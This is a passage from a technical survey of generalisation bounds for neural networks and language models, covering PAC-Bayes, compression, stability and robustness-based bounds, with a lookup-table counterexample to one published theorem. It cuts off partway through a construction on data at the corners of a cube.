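B(f) = √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A natural prior comes from file compression. If a code fixed in advance describes f in b bits, we can set P(f) = 2^(−b), which makes ln(1/P(f)) about 0.69b. This term is small for a model with a short description, however many other models the algorithm could have returned.

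Some families are infinite, like the rules that switch from A to B at any real number. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a family is the size of the largest set of points it can label in every possible way. It is 1 for these switching rules, since none of them can label a lower point B and a higher one A. They can label k points in only k + 1 ways, and a VC bound counts these labellings instead of counting the candidates, as the union bound does. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, a standard VC bound adds about 30 percentage points to the training error, compared with 6 for the earlier union bound over 101 switching points.

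Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a family can match coin-flip labels on the actual inputs. It ranges from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match every time). The bound on classification error is the training error plus this number and a small term like Hoeffding's.

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") covers a randomised network, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q for every prediction. The prior P is now a distribution over weights, chosen before seeing the data, and Q is the posterior, which training may choose freely. In the version that Bazinet and colleagues state, with probability at least 1 − δ,

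average R ≤ average R̂ + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n),

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, and it is zero when the two distributions coincide. Suppose both add Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to the weights, P around the starting weights and Q around the trained ones. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights divided by 2τ². More noise makes it smaller, but the network has to keep working with noisy weights.

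Algorithmic stability puts the burden on the training procedure. Suppose replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss at any point by at most β. The population loss and the training loss then both move only slightly with each example, which leads to

R ≤ R̂ + β + (2nβ + 1)·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If β is 1/n, the margin at n = 1,000 is 11.7 points, but if β is 1/√n, this bound is vacuous. In *Stability and Generalization* (2002), Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that methods such as ridge regression, which penalise large weights, achieve a β proportional to 1/n. They measured loss on a continuous scale, which matters because β can be 1 for the plain error rate. With training points at 0.2 and 0.8 on our line, moving the second to 0.9 shifts the model's switch point from 0.5 to 0.55, which changes the loss at 0.52 from 0 to 1.

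### Why uniform bounds fail for large networks

VC and Rademacher bounds are uniform, meaning they hold for every function in the family at once. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, showed how uninformative such bounds can be. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached zero training error, but it classified about 10% of test images correctly, which is chance. The same architecture trained on the true labels also reached zero training error and classified 86% to 89% of test images correctly.

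A family that can fit random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, so the bound is vacuous even for the network trained on true labels. A union bound over all the functions the network can represent is even looser, adding roughly 1,900 percentage points to the error bound at 32 bits per parameter. Norm-based bounds, which use the sizes of the weights instead of their number, don't solve this problem. Bazinet and colleagues computed one for a CIFAR-10 network and got 3.8 × 10²¹ percent.

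Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* that even shrinking the family to the networks that training produces can fail to fix this. They construct a problem in which each input has a small component that indicates the class and a much longer component of random noise. Training stores both. The noise in a new input is almost perpendicular to all the stored noise, so it hardly affects the score, and the model classifies the input correctly.

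Reversing the noise in every training example while keeping the labels gives a dataset exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. If the class component adds 4 to the score for the right class and an example's own stored noise adds 32, the total after the reversal is 4 − 32 = −28, and the model gets every example wrong. A uniform bound has to cover this model on this typical dataset, where its error rate is 100% although its population error is close to zero, so the bound must allow a gap of nearly 1. Strictly, this defeats only two-sided bounds, because the sample error here exceeds the population error. The standard proofs do give two-sided bounds.

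The argument doesn't apply to bounds computed from held-out data. It also doesn't rule out a bound on a simpler network that behaves much like the original, and most of the successes have come from bounds of this kind.

### Randomised networks

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with about 471,000 parameters in the ordinary way on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, to classify whether each digit was below 5. They then added noise to the weights and adjusted both the weights and the amount of noise on each one to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The randomised network had a training error of 2.8% and a divergence from the prior of about 5,100. The resulting bound on its error was 16.1%, compared with a test error of 3.4%.

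The square-root formula would have given about 24%. Dziugaite and Roy reported a tighter version that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two error rates instead of their difference, which helps most when training error is small. The guarantee covers only the randomised network, not the ordinary network they started from, which had a lower test error of 1.8%.

In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) trained with objectives that stay tight at small losses. They also learned the centre of the prior from one part of the data and computed the bound on the rest. The bound is valid because the prior doesn't depend on the examples used to compute it. Bazinet and colleagues ran this method on the ten-class digit task with a network pretrained on 20% of the training data, and the bound was 2.28% when the test error was 0.82%. On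 CIFAR-10, after pretraining on 60% or 70% of the training data, the bound was 14.04% and the test error was 11.33%.

These bounds are far tighter than the first, but the divergences were only 4.7 and 1.6 because nearly all the learning had happened in the prior, on data excluded from the bound. The remaining examples therefore served almost as a held-out set.

### Compressed language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln of the probability it gave to the actual next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, giving every token equal probability results in a loss of about 11, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 14%.

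Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used the code-length prior to obtain the first error bounds for these models that were better than random guessing. They treated whole documents as the independent data points, since neighbouring tokens depend on each other. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the model had to be compressed by a factor of over 100. The compressed model, which is the one the bound covers, performed far worse than the original.

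A second 2024 paper by Lotfi's group counts tokens instead of documents, which gives far more data points and allows much milder compression. Finzi and colleagues tightened the bound by using how much the loss varies from token to token. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open models with published training data, after rounding the parameters to 4 bits each. For a typical case with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, they calculate a margin of about 1.8, which added to a training loss of 2 gives 3.8, well below 11.

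This bound covers a rounded model with a little random guessing mixed into its predictions. It is also limited because its population loss keeps the contexts of the training text and redraws only the next token. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation to whole new sequences still needs an explanation.

A rounded model always takes some number of bits per parameter to store, even if it has learned almost nothing. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) encode the training process instead of the parameters. A student model proposes samples of text from its own distribution, and a teacher model, trained on real data, picks one for the student to train on. Anyone who has the student's starting point and the random seed can replay the training from the list of picks. A pick takes few bits to record when teacher and student already agree. For models with a billion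 parameters, the resulting bounds, which apply to the student and not the teacher, are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding would be even if rounding did not make the model any worse.

Zhu and colleagues bound the share of tasks solved, which is closer to what users care about. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, by rewarding answers that a program could check. A large adjustment to the weights served as the teacher. They then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The teacher's complexity doesn't affect the bound, because the complexity penalty depends only on the student's final encoding.

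For mathematics, that code takes 7,726 bits, and there are 456,285 training problems. The formula subtracts 7.7 percentage points from the measured accuracy because the training problems are a random sample, another 1.0 because the model's answers are random, and 2.2 because Zhu and colleagues scored only 4,096 of the problems. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, but the teacher has no guarantee.

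In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026), the compressed model is the one meant for use. It is a judge that labels a prompt and response as safe or unsafe, made by slightly adjusting an existing safety model. In the most extreme compression of a model with eight billion parameters, the adjustment consists of 32 two-bit numbers and one 16-bit scale, or 80 bits in all. Using a separate scale for each layer would bring it to 576 bits. With 10,000 labelled examples, the simple formula for B(f) would add about 5 percentage points for the 80-bit code and 14 for the 576-bit code. The bound therefore covers the deployed judge, provided that the operator deploys the compressed version.

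Both results use the frozen base model as part of the code, so the model must be independent of the examples in the bound, as Lamb and colleagues state. This condition is hard to check. The mathematics problems that Zhu and colleagues used come from a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in 2026. If its developers trained it on those problems, the prior depended on the sample and the theorem doesn't apply, and a held-out test on the same problems would be invalid too.

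Short descriptions can also give a valid bound when held-out data has been reused too often. An AI agent doing research may try hundreds of models on the same validation set, after which Hoeffding's bound for a single fixed model no longer holds. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) has the agent condense its findings into a short message, from which a second agent rebuilds the model without access to the validation data. The bound then depends on the number of possible messages instead of the number of models tried. For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and 50,000 validation examples, the margin is about 10 percentage points. The bound applies directly only to the rebuilt model, not to the original.

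### Getting back to the original network

Bazinet and colleagues connect the stand-in to the original by a simple observation. Wherever the original network is wrong, either the stand-in is wrong too or the two disagree. So

error of the original ≤ error of the stand-in + rate of disagreement.

Estimating how often the network and its stand-in disagree requires fresh inputs but no labels, and the exact binomial calculation turns the estimate into a bound. On handwritten digits, with a compressed stand-in, the guaranteed upper bound on the unmodified network's error was 3.45%, compared with a test error of 0.50%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 35.06% and the test error was 5.84%.

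The second result is loose because most of the weak stand-in's mistakes count twice. They contribute to its own bound of 20.15%, and they count again as disagreements because the original got those images right. The roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement had labels in this experiment. Using those labels in Hoeffding's bound would have given about 7.4% at the same 99% confidence.

The held-out theorem of Zhu and colleagues would have given a margin of 2.4 points with 4,096 fresh mathematics problems, compared with 10.9 for the training-set bound, and it could have given a guarantee for the teacher too. Lamb and colleagues defend bounds computed from training data on the grounds that labelled safety data are scarce and that a held-out bound gives no insight into why a model generalises. The second reason seems stronger. For somebody who only wants to know the error rate of a finished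 model and can spare a thousand labels, the held-out bound is usually the better tool.

### The lookup-table test

The extreme case that Bousquet and colleagues describe is in effect a lookup table of the training set. It makes no training errors, but its population error is 100% if new inputs don't repeat old ones. Any valid bound must therefore either be at least 100% for the table or have a condition that excludes it.

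| Bound | Result for the lookup table |
|---|---|
| Held-out data | The table is wrong on every held-out point, so the bound is at least 100% |
| VC dimension | Lookup tables can label any set of points in any way, so the dimension is infinite |
| Rademacher complexity | Lookup tables fit coin flips perfectly, so the added term is 1 |
| Code length | The code must list the training inputs, and at three bits or more for each, B exceeds 1 |
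| Stability | Replacing a training example changes the loss there from 0 to 1, so β is 1 |

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) presents a bound that appears to avoid all these drawbacks. It applies to any trained model, without compression, noise or held-out labels. To compute it, one divides the space of examples into K regions, counts the training points in each (n₁, n₂ and so on), and adds a margin computed from these counts to the training error. The data must be iid, the loss must have an upper limit, and the choice of regions must not depend on the training set or the model. The theorem explicitly allows the model to depend on the training data and doesn't exclude a lookup table.

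Take inputs spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1, a million training points, and 1,000 equal regions with about 1,000 points in each. Than and Phan's own settings split the 5% chance of failure into 0.04 and 0.01 and set a constant γ to 1.033. For a loss of 0 or 1, the margin is the sum of two terms:

first term = √(u · ln(1/0.04)), with u = γ/2n + (γ²/2)·Σ(nᵢ/n)² + γ²·√((2/n)·ln(2K/0.01))

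second term = (1 + √2)·√L · Σ√nᵢ / n + 4KL/n, with L = ln(4K/0.01)

Here u is about 0.0058 and L is 12.9. The first term is 0.137 and the second is 0.326. The theorem therefore bounds the lookup table's population error at 46%, with probability at least 95%. Its actual population error is 100% for every possible training set, so the theorem is false as stated, and so is the more general one from which Than and Phan derive it.

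Than and Phan's proof goes wrong at the step that made Hoeffding's argument work. They replace the trained model with a fixed function, then treat the training points in each region as independent draws given that function. But knowing which function training returned can reveal a great deal about the training points, and for the lookup table it reveals all of them. The proof equates the expected training loss in a region with the population loss there, although for the table the training loss is 0 and the population loss is 1.

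Their results on ImageNet therefore can't count as guarantees. With the simplest choice of regions, the reported figure for each of the 30 networks is its training error plus 36.65 points. A lookup table of the ImageNet training set would have no training error, so it would get 36.65%, lower than any of the 30. Bazinet and colleagues used the same bound as a baseline and criticised it as nearly trivial, at 86.6% on handwritten digits and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90%. The counterexample raises a more basic problem, because it shows that the bound can be false as well as loose.

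Changing the regions or constants would not help. The lookup table and a perfect classifier have the same training error and the same counts in every region, so any formula that uses only those numbers must give both the same bound, which has to be 100% to hold for the table. A valid bound below 100% must also use information that distinguishes the two, such as how the model behaves between the training points.

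## Theorems that extend training-point guarantees to new points

A lookup table that only memorises the training set has a certified radius of zero at every training point, because its answer changes as soon as the input moves. Large certified radii therefore rule out such a table, and several theorems use this fact to bound population error. The most direct one takes only a few lines to prove.

### The coverage inequality

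Fix a trained model f and a radius r. Call a training point an anchor if the model classifies it correctly and has a certificate of radius r there. Now draw a new labelled point x. If x lies within r of an anchor, the model must give x the anchor's label, so the prediction can be wrong only if the true label of x is different. If x lies farther than r from every anchor, the certificates say nothing about it. Every error falls under one of these two cases, and therefore

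R(f) ≤ P(x is farther than r from every anchor) + P(x is within r of an anchor with a different label).

In the example on the line, the anchors are 0.2 and 0.8, and the model's true error is 10%. With r = 0.1, the two regions cover 40% of the interval and contain no mislabelled points, so the bound is 60%. With r = 0.2, the bound is 20%. Just below r = 0.3, the regions cover everything, but the region around 0.2 includes the strip from 0.4 to 0.5, where the true class is B. The first term is 0 and the second is 10%, so the bound equals the model's true error.

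Both terms are probabilities over new data, so estimating them requires a sample separate from the training set, where every anchor lies at distance zero from itself. New inputs are enough to estimate the first term, but the second also requires their labels. Anyone who has those labels can count the model's errors directly and get a number no larger than the sum of the two terms. The inequality is therefore useful mainly when labels are scarce and there is independent reason to think that different classes lie more than r apart.

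For images, the first term is the problem. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. A common ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, which makes the certified region a box with sides of 16/255. This box covers (16/255)^3072 of the unit cube, or about 10^−3694. The boxes around all 50,000 training images together cover at most 10^−3689. To fill the cube, each of the 50,000 boxes would need sides of more than 0.996.

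That calculation is inconclusive because new images are not spread evenly over the cube. Almost every point in the cube looks like television static, and the inequality applies only to inputs that people feed to the model.

### How far new images lie from old ones

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, assume that the images of each class lie on a surface of low dimension k in the d-dimensional space. Both terms of the coverage inequality are zero if surfaces of different classes are at least 2r apart, the model is correct and constant within r of every training point, and every point on the surfaces is within r of a training point.

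The number of training points this takes doesn't depend on d, but it grows exponentially with k. On a flat k-dimensional sheet with sides of length 1, a regular grid that puts every point of the sheet within 0.1 of a training point needs 10,000 points if k is 4, about 175,000 if k is 5, and about a trillion if k is 10.

Balls that just cover the sheet also leave most of the space around it uncovered. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, when a two-dimensional sheet lies in 3,072 dimensions, a grid of balls just large enough to cover it fills at most 0.1% of the space within one ball's radius of the sheet. This doesn't affect population error, because ordinary inputs lie on the sheet. But an attacker can start from a new image and move off the sheet, and the certificates at the training points cover almost none of the places the attacker can reach.

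Nobody knows k for photographs, but the distances are easy to measure. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), a privacy study, reports that the mean squared difference between held-out CIFAR-10 images and their nearest training images averaged 0.1284, with colour values scaled from −1 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is a root-mean-square difference of about 0.18 per colour value. The largest difference in any single colour value between two images is at least as big as the root-mean-square difference, so for an image at this average, every training image lies at least about 0.18 away in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly six times 8/255.

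Some images are much closer than average. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for CIFAR-10 test images with a duplicate in the training set. They used a network to find the most similar training image for each test image, then inspected the pairs by eye. They found 286 duplicates among 10,000 test images, counting recoloured, shifted and merely very similar pictures. A training image within 8/255 of a test image in every colour value would look the same to a person, so it should be among these. The first term at that radius is therefore about 97% or more, whichever model one certifies. (An earlier count by another team put duplicates at 8%, which would still leave 92% uncovered.)

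A network that Barz and Denzler trained made no errors on the duplicates and had an error rate of 5.3% on the whole test set. When they replaced the duplicates with new pictures, the error rate rose only to 5.8%. So the network was right about most images that no certificate at a training point could have covered. The coverage inequality still counts every uncovered image as an error.

The second term is in much better shape. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distances in four datasets were:

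| Dataset | Between a test and a training image | Between two training images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

For SVHN, the figure for training images excludes three of 73,257 examples, among them an image that appears twice with different labels. Restricted ImageNet also has a few such pairs. No model can classify both copies correctly, let alone certify them.

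None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 8/255 of a training image with a different label. If the test images are a random sample, the second term is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, by an exact binomial calculation. Almost all of the bound's looseness therefore comes from the first term.

Larger certified radii can't do much to cover new images. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, and correctly certified regions with different labels can't overlap, so no model can certify every training image correctly at a radius of 0.106 or more. The average held-out image is at least 0.18 from its nearest training image. A single radius for all training images would therefore leave the average new image uncovered, though individual training images may have room for larger regions.

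Yang and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same measurements. They prove that if classes are at least 2r apart over the whole distribution, some classifier is both correct and constant within r of every input that can occur. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible example. Moving a class A example by at most r leaves it within r of class A and at least r from every other class, so A is still at least as close as the others. But this classifier depends on every possible example of each class, and a training set contains only a few. The theorem therefore establishes that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but doesn't provide a way to find one. Yang and colleagues also caution that separation in a finite dataset doesn't guarantee separation in the distribution.

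A model that gets new images right has to extrapolate in some sense. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training set, so no weighted average of training images reproduces it. In pixel space the test images are rather far from the hull, but the model's decision boundaries usually run very close to both training and test images. Distance from the training data also seems to matter for robustness. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) found that, for a CIFAR model trained to resist attacks, the success rate of attacks at radius 8/255 correlated strongly with a test image's distance from the training set.

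That study measured distance between features, the numbers that a network's later layers compute from an image. The coverage inequality also holds for features. *OCCAM* (2024) found that in the feature space of several pretrained networks, the distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in a sample quickly approached 0 as the sample grew, so the first term of the inequality could be small. But two images of different classes may have nearly the same features, so the second term has to be measured again in feature space. A certificate in feature space also gives no protection against small changes to pixels without a proven limit on how far those changes can move the features.

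### Cells in place of balls

The coverage inequality needs fresh data. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proved a theorem that needs only the training set. Before seeing the data, divide the space of all possible labelled examples into K cells. Suppose that, for the trained model, the loss on any training example differs by at most v from the loss on any other possible example in the same cell. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the data are iid, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

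|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ v + √((2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(1/δ)) / n).

The average loss on new examples can differ from the training loss for two reasons, which the proof treats separately. Within a cell, the two differ by at most v. The training set may also contain the cells in the wrong proportions. For example, 2% of its examples might come from a cell that has a probability of 3%. If t is the sum of the absolute values of these discrepancies over all cells, the wrong proportions can change the average loss by at most t, because no loss exceeds 1.

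For the total to reach t, the training set must over-represent some group of cells by at least t/2. For any one group, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−nt²/2). There are 2^K groups, so by the union bound, the total reaches t with probability at most 2^K · exp(−nt²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root in the theorem.

Certificates can make v zero. Xu and Mannor choose cells small enough that any two inputs in a cell are within r of each other, and give each label its own set of cells. If a training example has a certificate of radius r, every other example in its cell has the same predicted class and the same label, and so the same loss. A new example can still fall into a cell with no training example, either because no training input is nearby or because the nearby ones have a different label. The square-root term accounts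 for both cases, because an empty cell with a large probability creates a large discrepancy between that probability and the cell's share of the training examples.

In practice, some training points lie too close to a decision boundary to have a certificate of radius r. A relaxed version of the theorem adds the share of such points to the bound. On the line, suppose a model trained on 1,000 points switches labels very near 0.4. With 20 intervals of width 0.05 and two labels, K is 40 and the square-root term in the bound is 0.248 at δ = 0.05. About 10% of the training points lie within 0.05 of the switch and lack a certificate of that radius, so the gap is at most about 35 percentage points, compared with 6 from the union bound over 101 switching points.

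The cells also have to be fixed in advance, but the certified radii are known only after training. Xu and Mannor handle this by dividing δ among all possible values of K, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K(K + 1)/δ). In the example, this raises the square root from 0.248 to 0.276.

The bound requires too many cells to be useful for photographs. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone reaches 1 at K ≈ 36,000 cells, which makes the bound vacuous. Halving each of 15 axes produces 32,768 cells, and halving a sixteenth would exceed the limit. Once the ten labels have their own cells, only 11 of an image's 3,072 axes can be halved, or 5 if the square-root term must stay within 10 percentage points. A certificate of radius 8/255 requires cells no wider than 8/255, which means 32 slices along every axis and about 10^4624 cells before counting labels.

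Xu and Mannor also prove that a learning algorithm generalises as n grows if and only if it satisfies a weaker kind of robustness. This weak robustness requires that, for nearly all possible test sets of size n, the average loss isn't much higher than the training loss, which is close to a definition of generalising. It doesn't require the prediction to be constant anywhere, so the result doesn't imply that certified radii are necessary for low error on new data.

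### Counting only the occupied cells

When all K cells are equally likely, the discrepancies really do add up to something of order √(K/n), so no proof can remove the square root of K for every distribution. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, observe that real data tend to crowd into a few cells. If T is the number of cells that contain at least one training example, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, their bound on R(f) − R̂(f) is

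v + (1 + √2)·√(T·L/n) + 2·T·L/n, with L = ln(2K/δ).

The empty cells are the difficult part of the proof, since there may be an enormous number of them. Kawaguchi and colleagues avoid handling them one by one. The probability of landing in an empty cell is 1 minus the probability of landing in an occupied one, so they only need to show that the T occupied cells don't have much less probability than their share of the training set.

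With 50,000 examples and a million cells, only ten of which contain data, the margin at δ = 0.05 is about 15 percentage points, compared with 527 under the original theorem.

Kawaguchi and colleagues counted cells for standard image datasets, using boxes of width 0.1, and found T to be extremely small compared with K. This comparison makes the theorem look stronger than it is, because n images can't occupy more than n cells, while CIFAR-10 has 10^3072 boxes of that width. L, the logarithm of this number, is about 7,077. Even if all 50,000 images were in one box, the margin would be 119 percentage points.

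Coarser cells reduce K. In another experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues used a random matrix to reduce each image to three numbers, and divided the resulting space into 100 cells. The training images occupied fewer than 30 of them. For 60,000 images and 29 occupied cells, the new formula gives a margin of 16 points and the original gives 5. The new formula has larger constants, so it does better here only if the images occupy at most two cells. Kawaguchi and colleagues also have a sharper version that uses the average loss in each cell, but nobody can compute that from training data. Whichever formula is used, certificates of radius 8/255 can't make v small in these cells, because two images that share the three numbers may be very far apart in pixel space.

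In *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, Than, Phan and Vu (2024) point out another weakness of both theorems. With a loss of 0 or 1, v equals 1 if the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong in even one occupied cell. Suppose 1% of inputs are so ambiguous that both labels are equally likely. The best possible classifier has a population error of 0.5%, but v is 1 however much data one collects and however finely one divides the cells.

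They fix this by weighting each cell's variation by the cell's share of the training set, instead of using only the largest variation. If the ambiguous inputs have their own cell, v falls from 1 to about 0.01. For a loss of 0 or 1, this isn't really new. Each cell's variation is then 0 or 1, so the weighted sum equals the share of training points in mixed cells. The relaxed theorem of Xu and Mannor already adds that share to its bound.

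Than and colleagues give two other versions. One replaces the largest difference in loss within a cell with the average difference. The other drops the training error and uses the average loss of new examples in each occupied cell. They computed every version for 20 networks trained on ImageNet, with 10,000 cells and δ = 0.01. The table shows the results for two of these networks, and its last row adds Hoeffding's bound for comparison.

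| Bound on population error | ResNet18 V1 | Swin Transformer B V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst cell decides (Kawaguchi and colleagues) | 152.7% | 134.5% |
| Largest difference in each cell, weighted | 152.7% | 134.2% |
| Average difference in each cell, weighted | 91.7% | 55.1% |
| Average loss in each cell, weighted | 62.5% | 44.4% |
| Hoeffding's inequality on 50,000 held-out labels | 30.9% | 16.6% |

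The networks' reported test errors are 30.2% and 15.9%. The weighted averages bring the bounds below 100% and rank the networks almost in order of accuracy. However, the average loss on new examples in a cell is a population quantity, which Than and colleagues estimated from the 50,000 labelled images of the ImageNet validation set, about five per cell. They made no allowance for the error in those estimates, so the figures aren't strictly guarantees. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the same labels gives a much tighter bound, provided nobody used those images to choose the network.

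These theorems at least pass the lookup-table test. The table's average loss on new examples is 1 in every cell, so its bound is at least 100%. Than and Phan's later formula, which failed the test, uses only the training error where these theorems use the average loss on new examples. A certificate that covers a whole cell could supply part of the missing information without labels. A later section covers bounds that use the probability of verified regions in this way.

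### Comparing two datasets without probability

Every theorem so far assumes that new points come from the same distribution as the training points. Raginsky and Recht make that assumption only later. Their bounds instead use a measured dissimilarity between two datasets, and hold for any two datasets that meet the conditions, regardless of where the data came from.

Their first theorem concerns models that fit the old data exactly. Among all functions in some family that do so, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest norm, which one can think of as the least steep. Call it f_old, and let f_all be the function of smallest norm that fits the old and new data together. The dissimilarity D is the largest root-mean-square value that a function of norm 1 can take on the new inputs while being zero on all the old ones. If the family is a Hilbert space, meaning roughly that its functions add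 and project like ordinary vectors, then

mean squared error of f_old on the new data ≤ D² · (‖f_all‖² − ‖f_old‖²).

Both f_old and f_all fit the old data, so their difference is zero there. By the definition of D, the mean square of this difference on the new inputs is therefore at most D² times its squared norm. This mean square is the error of f_old on the new inputs, because f_all equals the labels there. The difference is also perpendicular to f_old, so by Pythagoras' theorem its squared norm is ‖f_all‖² − ‖f_old‖².

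In a simple example, the functions are linear in two inputs, f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and the norm of f is the length of the vector (w1, w2). The old data consist of the point (1, 0) with label 1, so the smallest-norm solution has weights (1, 0). For a new point (0.6, 0.8) with label 1, this solution predicts 0.6, so its squared error is 0.16. Fitting both points requires weights (1, 0.5), which raises the squared norm from 1 to 1.25. The distance D from the new input to the line through the origin and the old input is 0.8. The bound is D² times the increase in squared norm, or 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16, which equals the squared error. In Hilbert spaces of this kind, the inequality is always an equality for a single new point.

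Now suppose the new input is (2, 0). It lies at distance 1 from the old input, but D is zero, because a linear function that is zero at (1, 0) must also be zero at (2, 0). Knowing the family of functions lets one training point determine the answer at a distant point. A certificate can't do this because its guarantee stops at the edge of its region.

We can compute D without the new labels, but we need them to compute ‖f_all‖. To predict the error in advance, we have to assume that some function with norm at most b fits all the points, and replace ‖f_all‖ with b. This is an assumption about the world, as iid sampling is.

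Their result for classification comes closest to turning certified radii at training points into a guarantee elsewhere. A hard-margin support vector machine is a linear classifier that separates the training points of two classes and keeps the closest of them as far as possible from the boundary. Call that smallest distance ρ. Since the boundary is flat, every training point has a certified Euclidean radius of ρ, or of anything just below it. Let s be the length of the longest training input. Now remove one training point, retrain on the rest, check the prediction on the missing point, and repeat for each of the n points. Raginsky and Recht prove that

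share of removed points that the retrained models get wrong ≤ s² / (ρ²·n).

(For simplicity, the boundary passes through the origin.) If s is 20 times ρ and n is 10,000, at most 4% of the removed points are misclassified. The input dimension doesn't appear in the formula, whereas the number of cells in Xu and Mannor's theorem grows exponentially with it.

This is because only some of the training points determine the boundary. The optimal weights are a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1) and by a non-negative coefficient that measures the point's influence on the boundary. Removing a point whose coefficient is zero changes nothing. The retrained model can misclassify a removed point only if that point's coefficient was at least 1/s². Since the coefficients add up to 1/ρ², at most s²/ρ² points can have coefficients that large.

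So far this result applies only to one dataset. To extend it to new examples, Raginsky and Recht assume iid sampling. They draw n + 1 examples, train on the first n and test on the last. Each example was equally likely to come last, so the expected error on the last one equals the expected share of errors when each example is left out in turn. If some linear classifier separates all possible examples with a distance of at least ρ, the expected population error is therefore at most s²/(ρ²·n), where s now limits the length of every possible input. This bound holds on average over training sets, not with probability 1 − δ. Vapnik and Chervonenkis published a version of it in 1974, but they assumed iid data from the start.

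The interpolation theorem uses iid sampling in much the same way. The expected error after m examples is at most s² times the expected increase in squared norm when one more example is added. Summing these increases from m = 1 to n cancels the intermediate norms and leaves at most b², so the average of the n expected errors is at most s²·b²/n.

These arguments are hard to repeat for a neural network. The first proof requires the difference between two fitted functions to belong to the same family, but the difference between two networks with the same architecture usually isn't a network with that architecture. The second needs a convex problem, in which the contributions of the training points fully account for the solution. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its weights, and many different sets of weights may fit the training data equally well. Freezing all the layers except the last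 makes the model linear in the remaining weights. But if the frozen layers were trained on the same training set, a new example is no longer interchangeable with the old ones, and the last step of the argument fails.

Raginsky and Recht prove a theorem that restricts the loss only near the best solutions. There, the slope of the loss, as a function of the model, must change smoothly and grow at least in proportion to the distance from the nearest best solution. Then some model that minimises the loss on the old data has close to the lowest possible loss on the new data, with a gap that depends on how much the slopes of the loss differ between the old and new data. If there is only one minimiser, this is a generalisation bound for the trained model. A large network may have many minimisers, and the theorem doesn't identify which one is good or show that training will find it.

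## Theorems on what certified data cannot rule out

Two networks can have nearly identical weights and zero error on the same data, yet differ completely in robustness. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, construct such a pair. They also construct data on which a network has a robustness certificate at every available point but is unstable at a future point.

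### Data on the corners of a cube

In this construction, the inputs of class A are the 2^d corners of a d-dimensional cube centred on the origin. Every coordinate of a corner is 1/√d or −1/√d, so all the corners are at distance 1 from the origin. Class A makes up half of the data and its corners are equally likely, so each has probability 1/2^(d+1). The inputs of class B also lie at distance 1 from the origin, but outside a somewhat larger cube.

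Take d = 10. The corners then have coordinates of ±0.316. Suppose that every class B input has at least one coordinate beyond ±0.379.

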